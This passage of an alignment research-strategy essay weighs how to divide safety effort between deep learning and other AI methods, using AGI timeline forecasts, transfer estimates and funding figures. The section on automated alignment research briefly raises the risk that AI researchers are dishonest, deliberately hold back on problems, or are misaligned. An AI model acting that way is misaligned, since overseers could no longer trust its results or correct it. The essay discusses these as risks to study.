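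The model leaves out the time that future researchers will have to correct a bad split if AGI takes 30 years. If they could correct it completely, today's split would matter only if AGI came soon, and we should set it by *p*₁ alone, at 95 to 5. But a complete correction is unlikely, because some theoretical work may take decades however many people join later. With these numbers, the best share for deep learning is probably between 82% and 95%.

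### When work carries over

So far the model treats work on deep learning as useless if AGI turns out to be something else. Let *t* be the fraction of it that would still help. The effective effort on other methods is then the direct effort plus *t* times the effort on deep learning, and the best split becomes:

share for deep learning = 0.82 / (1 − *t*), up to a maximum of 100%

If a tenth of the work on deep learning also applies to other methods, deep learning should get 91% of the effort. If 18% or more applies, deep learning should get all of it, because that work already gives other methods their full share.

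That is a lot to conclude from one small fraction, and it assumes that the carried-over work can substitute for the missing work, which might not be true. Better ways to supervise a learning system could help with the brain-like AGI that Byrnes expects, but people could do any amount of that work without learning how to write its reward function.

Transfer also runs the other way, since theory meant for any kind of AI should help with neural networks too. If *s* is the fraction of work on other methods that also helps with deep learning, the share becomes:

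share for deep learning = 0.82 / (1 − *t*) − 0.18 × *s* / (1 − *s*)

With *t* at 0.1 and *s* at 0.5, this gives 73%. Plausible amounts of transfer can therefore move the answer from about 70% to 100%, a wider range than most disagreements about the method would produce. Researchers could measure at least part of *t* now by trying existing safety tools on systems built in other ways.

Transfer is also a good reason to choose one deep learning project over another. At the 82 to 18 split, an extra hour is worth the same whether it goes to deep learning or to other methods. An hour that counts fully for deep learning and half for other methods is worth one and a half times as much as an hour that helps only with deep learning. This favours research on supervising any system that learns over research that depends on a particular network design.

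### How soon AGI might arrive

Forecasters disagree widely about *q*, partly because they define AGI differently.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones mostly by what an AI company would do. An Automated Coder exists once a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader asked in the comments on the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) whether this included designing a machine with hundreds of moving parts as well as an expert mechanical engineer would, and the reply was yes.

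In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update changed little. In it, Brendan Halstead gave an Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The AI Futures Project also said in the update that its forecasts assume progress as fast as technically feasible.

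Then METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, unless people deliberately slow development.

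The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In a survey in April and May, the Institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100. Assuming they did, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, and a median date of 2050. Multiplying the 80% and 25% medians gives very roughly a 20% chance by 2039, or perhaps 15% within ten years.

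The definitions explain some of the gap. A company might use a superhuman system internally for a year before selling it, the system might at first be too expensive to qualify, and panelists might be slow to agree that it was AGI. These delays could add a few years, but hardly two decades.

The wording of a survey question can shift forecasts by decades. In the latest AI Impacts survey, which 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024, respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey team can't fully explain the 56-year difference.

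The table keeps *p*₁ at 0.95 and *p*₂ at 0.5, and leaves out transfer. The *q* of 0.9 for the AI Futures Project is extrapolated from its forecasts for the next few years.

| *q* | Whose view it roughly matches | Chance that AGI is based on deep learning | Share for deep learning, *L* = 3 | Share for deep learning, *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 57% | 66% | 79% |
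| 0.5 | About halfway between the two | 73% | 84% | 91% |
| 0.9 | AI Futures Project | 91% | 93% | 95% |

Deep learning gets most of the effort in every row. The dates matter much more to people who work on other methods. If *L* is 10, about 21 of every 100 researchers in a field should work on other methods under the experts' forecast, but only five or six under the AI Futures Project's.

Recent track records favour the shorter forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies overestimated it only slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*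 also reports that both of its groups underestimated progress on three well-known tests. In this spring's survey, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR had already measured 3.1 hours for one model before the survey closed.

But all of these predictions covered a few months or years of measurable progress, and AGI may require abilities that the tests don't measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does far worse on real work than on METR's tasks. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend implied. This doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate, which was about Anthropic, and Naam says Anthropic hasn't released comparable data.

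The AI Futures Project's forecasts also change quickly. In August it gave an event less than a 4% chance, then saw it happen in November. That is a good reason to revise its dates, but also to trust its model less. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks a good plan has to work whether or not the crucial events happen that year.

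A deliberate slowdown would lower *q*, but only a large one would change the split much. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that cuts *q* from 0.9 to 0.4, the overall *q* becomes 0.75, and deep learning's share falls by only about one percentage point, to 94%.

The split depends much more on *p*₁ when timelines are short. At a *q* of 0.9, lowering *p*₁ from 0.95 to 0.85 raises the share for other methods from 5.5% to 15%. People who expect AGI soon should therefore focus more on whether anything could displace deep learning in the next few years than on whether it will last until 2050.

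### Work that may not pay off

Work on other methods may achieve less per hour, because nobody can run experiments on a successor that doesn't exist. If doubling the effort on other methods achieves only a fifth as much as doubling the effort on deep learning, and the other numbers stay the same, the weight on other methods drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The share for deep learning then rises from 82% to 96%.

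A fifth may be too pessimistic for successors people can already describe. Researchers can train small networks by evolution strategies today, and Byrnes can at least name the main parts of a brain-like AGI. A fifth is probably too optimistic for a method nobody has imagined. Theory that applies to any AI doesn't require guessing the method, but it is difficult for other reasons. After about ten years of work on agent foundations, MIRI still had no solution to its diamond problem.

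The usual argument for such work is that few people do it. If 97% of past effort went to deep learning, an extra hour on other methods would be worth about seven times as much as one on deep learning, under the original numbers. Even if that hour achieved only a fifth as much because the work is so hard, it would still be worth 1.4 times as much. At a *q* of 0.9, though, it would be worth only 1.9 times as much before allowing for difficulty and about 0.4 times as much afterwards. Neglect is therefore a good argument for this work if AGI is probably decades away, but a poor one if it is probably close.

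The logarithm also overstates the value of work in very small fields. Taken literally, it makes the first hour on any topic infinitely valuable, but the first people in a new field may spend years finding a question they can answer.

Slow research needs a separate calculation, because it can help only if AGI arrives after it is finished. For example, a project might finish at the end of 2030, and a forecaster might give AGI a 70% chance of arriving before then, 20% from 2031 to 2036 and 10% later. The 70% shouldn't affect the choice of topic, because the project would be too late in those cases whatever its topic. If the chance that AGI is built with deep learning is 80% from 2031 to 2036 and 50% after that, other methods get 30% of the weight, compared with about 5% in the table's bottom row. So even someone with short timelines could reasonably start a slow project on other methods, as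 long as they accept that it will probably come too late.

These percentages apply to the field as a whole, not to each researcher, because researchers aren't interchangeable. A mathematician who would produce three times as much in agent foundations as in interpretability should choose agent foundations, unless the same amount of interpretability work is worth more than three times as much. Nor should every researcher spend 18% of the week on methods other than deep learning, since it takes years to become expert in either. A funder can apply the split by hiring different people for each.

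### Automated alignment research

If AI systems could do alignment research, they might soon provide far more labour than human researchers ever could. OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to build an automated alignment researcher, but disbanded it the following year. Automating alignment research has become more urgent as AI companies automate the rest of their research.

Suppose people would do 1 million hours of alignment research before AGI, and AI systems would add 9 million equally good hours near the end of that period. Under logarithmic returns, an hour of human work today would be worth a tenth of what it would be worth without the AI work. This is a reason to postpone work that AI systems could do well.

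Automated researchers can't do the work needed before people can trust them, which is to find out whether they are honest, whether their results are right, and whether they would deliberately hold back on a problem. The first ones will almost certainly be neural networks, so this is work on deep learning even for someone who expects AGI to use another method. Automation is therefore a reason to study deep learning now and leave most of the alignment of its successor to the automated researchers.

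The plan could fail at this point. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build better AI would leave people in an extremely bad position. Alignment research is also harder to check than code, and a false proof that a system is safe could do more harm than no proof. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were much better at engineering than at research.

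The labour might also arrive late. In the August update from the AI Futures Project, Halstead suggests that weak judgement and poor alignment could hold back automated coding. If so, people would have to solve part of the problem before AI could help much with the rest.

Another difficulty with leaving deep learning's successor to automated researchers is that they could find a new method and train a large system with it within months, and a company might give most of its AI labour to that work and very little to safety. People could prepare by writing down what a safe successor would have to do, and how to test it, before anyone knows how it works. This would take little effort and give the automated researchers a clearer task.

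### Where the effort goes now

Public figures on how alignment research funding is divided are patchy. The grants Open Philanthropy made in 2022 and planned in 2025 come to about $55 million, mostly for work on neural networks. ARIA's programme on guaranteed-safe AI adds roughly $75 million for work that isn't tied to neural networks. On these figures alone, work on deep learning would get only a little over 40% of the money.

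That is surely far too low for the field as a whole. AI companies employ many safety researchers to study their own models, all of which are neural networks, and grant totals don't include this spending. ARIA's programme also counts as work on other methods only loosely, because it doesn't depend on which method is used and its researchers can use neural networks.

The evidence on staff is thinner still, but the departure of MIRI's agent foundations team points the other way from the grants.

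Suppose deep learning gets 95% of the effort. That is too much under the original numbers, which put the best share at 82%, and far too much if theory also helps with deep learning, which lowers the best share to 73%. It is about right under the AI Futures Project's timelines. It is slightly too little if more than 18% of work on deep learning carries over to other methods and little of the work on those methods carries back. Better data on spending would be useful, but they couldn't show that the field is neglecting other methods without better estimates of *q* and of transfer.

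### Choosing warning signs

Since the guesses are so uncertain, it helps to decide in advance which observations should change them. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to choose these observations. An earlier version, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), gives research prioritisation as one of its purposes.

Their method has three steps. First, organisers ask experts from many fields which milestones lie on the way to some event. They ask each expert only about what that expert knows, so a machine learning researcher describes the limits of the methods they use every day, and a psychologist describes the human abilities that machines lack. The experts then draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. Finally, they look for canaries, which are milestones with many outgoing arrows,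 or bottlenecks that everything later depends on.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this with the limitations that Cremer had collected in her 25 interviews, and found three candidates for high-level machine intelligence:

- representing things as separate, abstract parts that a system can recombine, which they think grammar and mathematics depend on
- flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise old interpretations
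- using concepts for things that nobody can see directly, such as number or intention

They drew the map themselves, without a group of experts, and describe it as far from definitive.

These canaries are early signs of powerful AI, but they don't show which method will produce it. The choice of research also depends on how a system reaches each milestone. GPT-6 Astra got part of the way to flexible memory by keeping notes, which raises *q* and makes a successor to deep learning look less necessary. If a system without gradient descent had made that progress first, *q* might have risen just as much, but *p*₁ would have fallen.

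A set of signs for this purpose could look like the table below. The two in the top row come from Sarma and colleagues.

| Observation | What it changes | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself, or substantially automates over half of AI research | Raises *q* | Move people to work on deep learning that can pay off within a year or two |
| Performance on real work stays flat for a year while computing power keeps growing | Lowers *q* and *p*₂ | Fund more theory and more work on other methods |
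| A method without gradient descent matches ordinary training at equal cost, at several sizes in a row | Lowers *p*₁ and *p*₂ | Find out at once which safety tools still work on it |
| Safety tools built for neural networks also work on a very different system | Raises *t* | Spend less on separate work for other methods |
| Leading models stop reasoning in readable text | None of these numbers | Move people from monitoring written reasoning to other work on deep learning |

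The response should be larger when the sign is more reliable. If a weak sign, such as Khanbayov and Kurban's counts of papers, raised the estimated chance of an early successor from 5% to 10%, the share for other methods would rise from 9% to 14%, with *q* at 0.5 and *L* at 10. A convincing demonstration at large scale might lower *p*₁ to 0.7, which would raise the share to 32%.

Cremer and Whittlestone suggest a low threshold because they would rather follow up some false alarms than miss a real warning. They also warn that a good map of milestones could speed up AI research by showing people what to work on. This danger seems greater for a successor to deep learning, since progress toward one may depend on a new idea rather than more money. A group that drew such a map could publish the signs to watch for but not the reasoning that connects them.

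Warning signs also help only if people have time to react, and if Alexander is right, a successor to deep learning could take over faster than a student can become an expert. If researchers wait for a sign before working on other methods, none of them will be ready when it appears. A field of 100 people could sensibly keep about five working on other methods even when the calculation with transfer gives zero, partly so that someone can recognise the sign.
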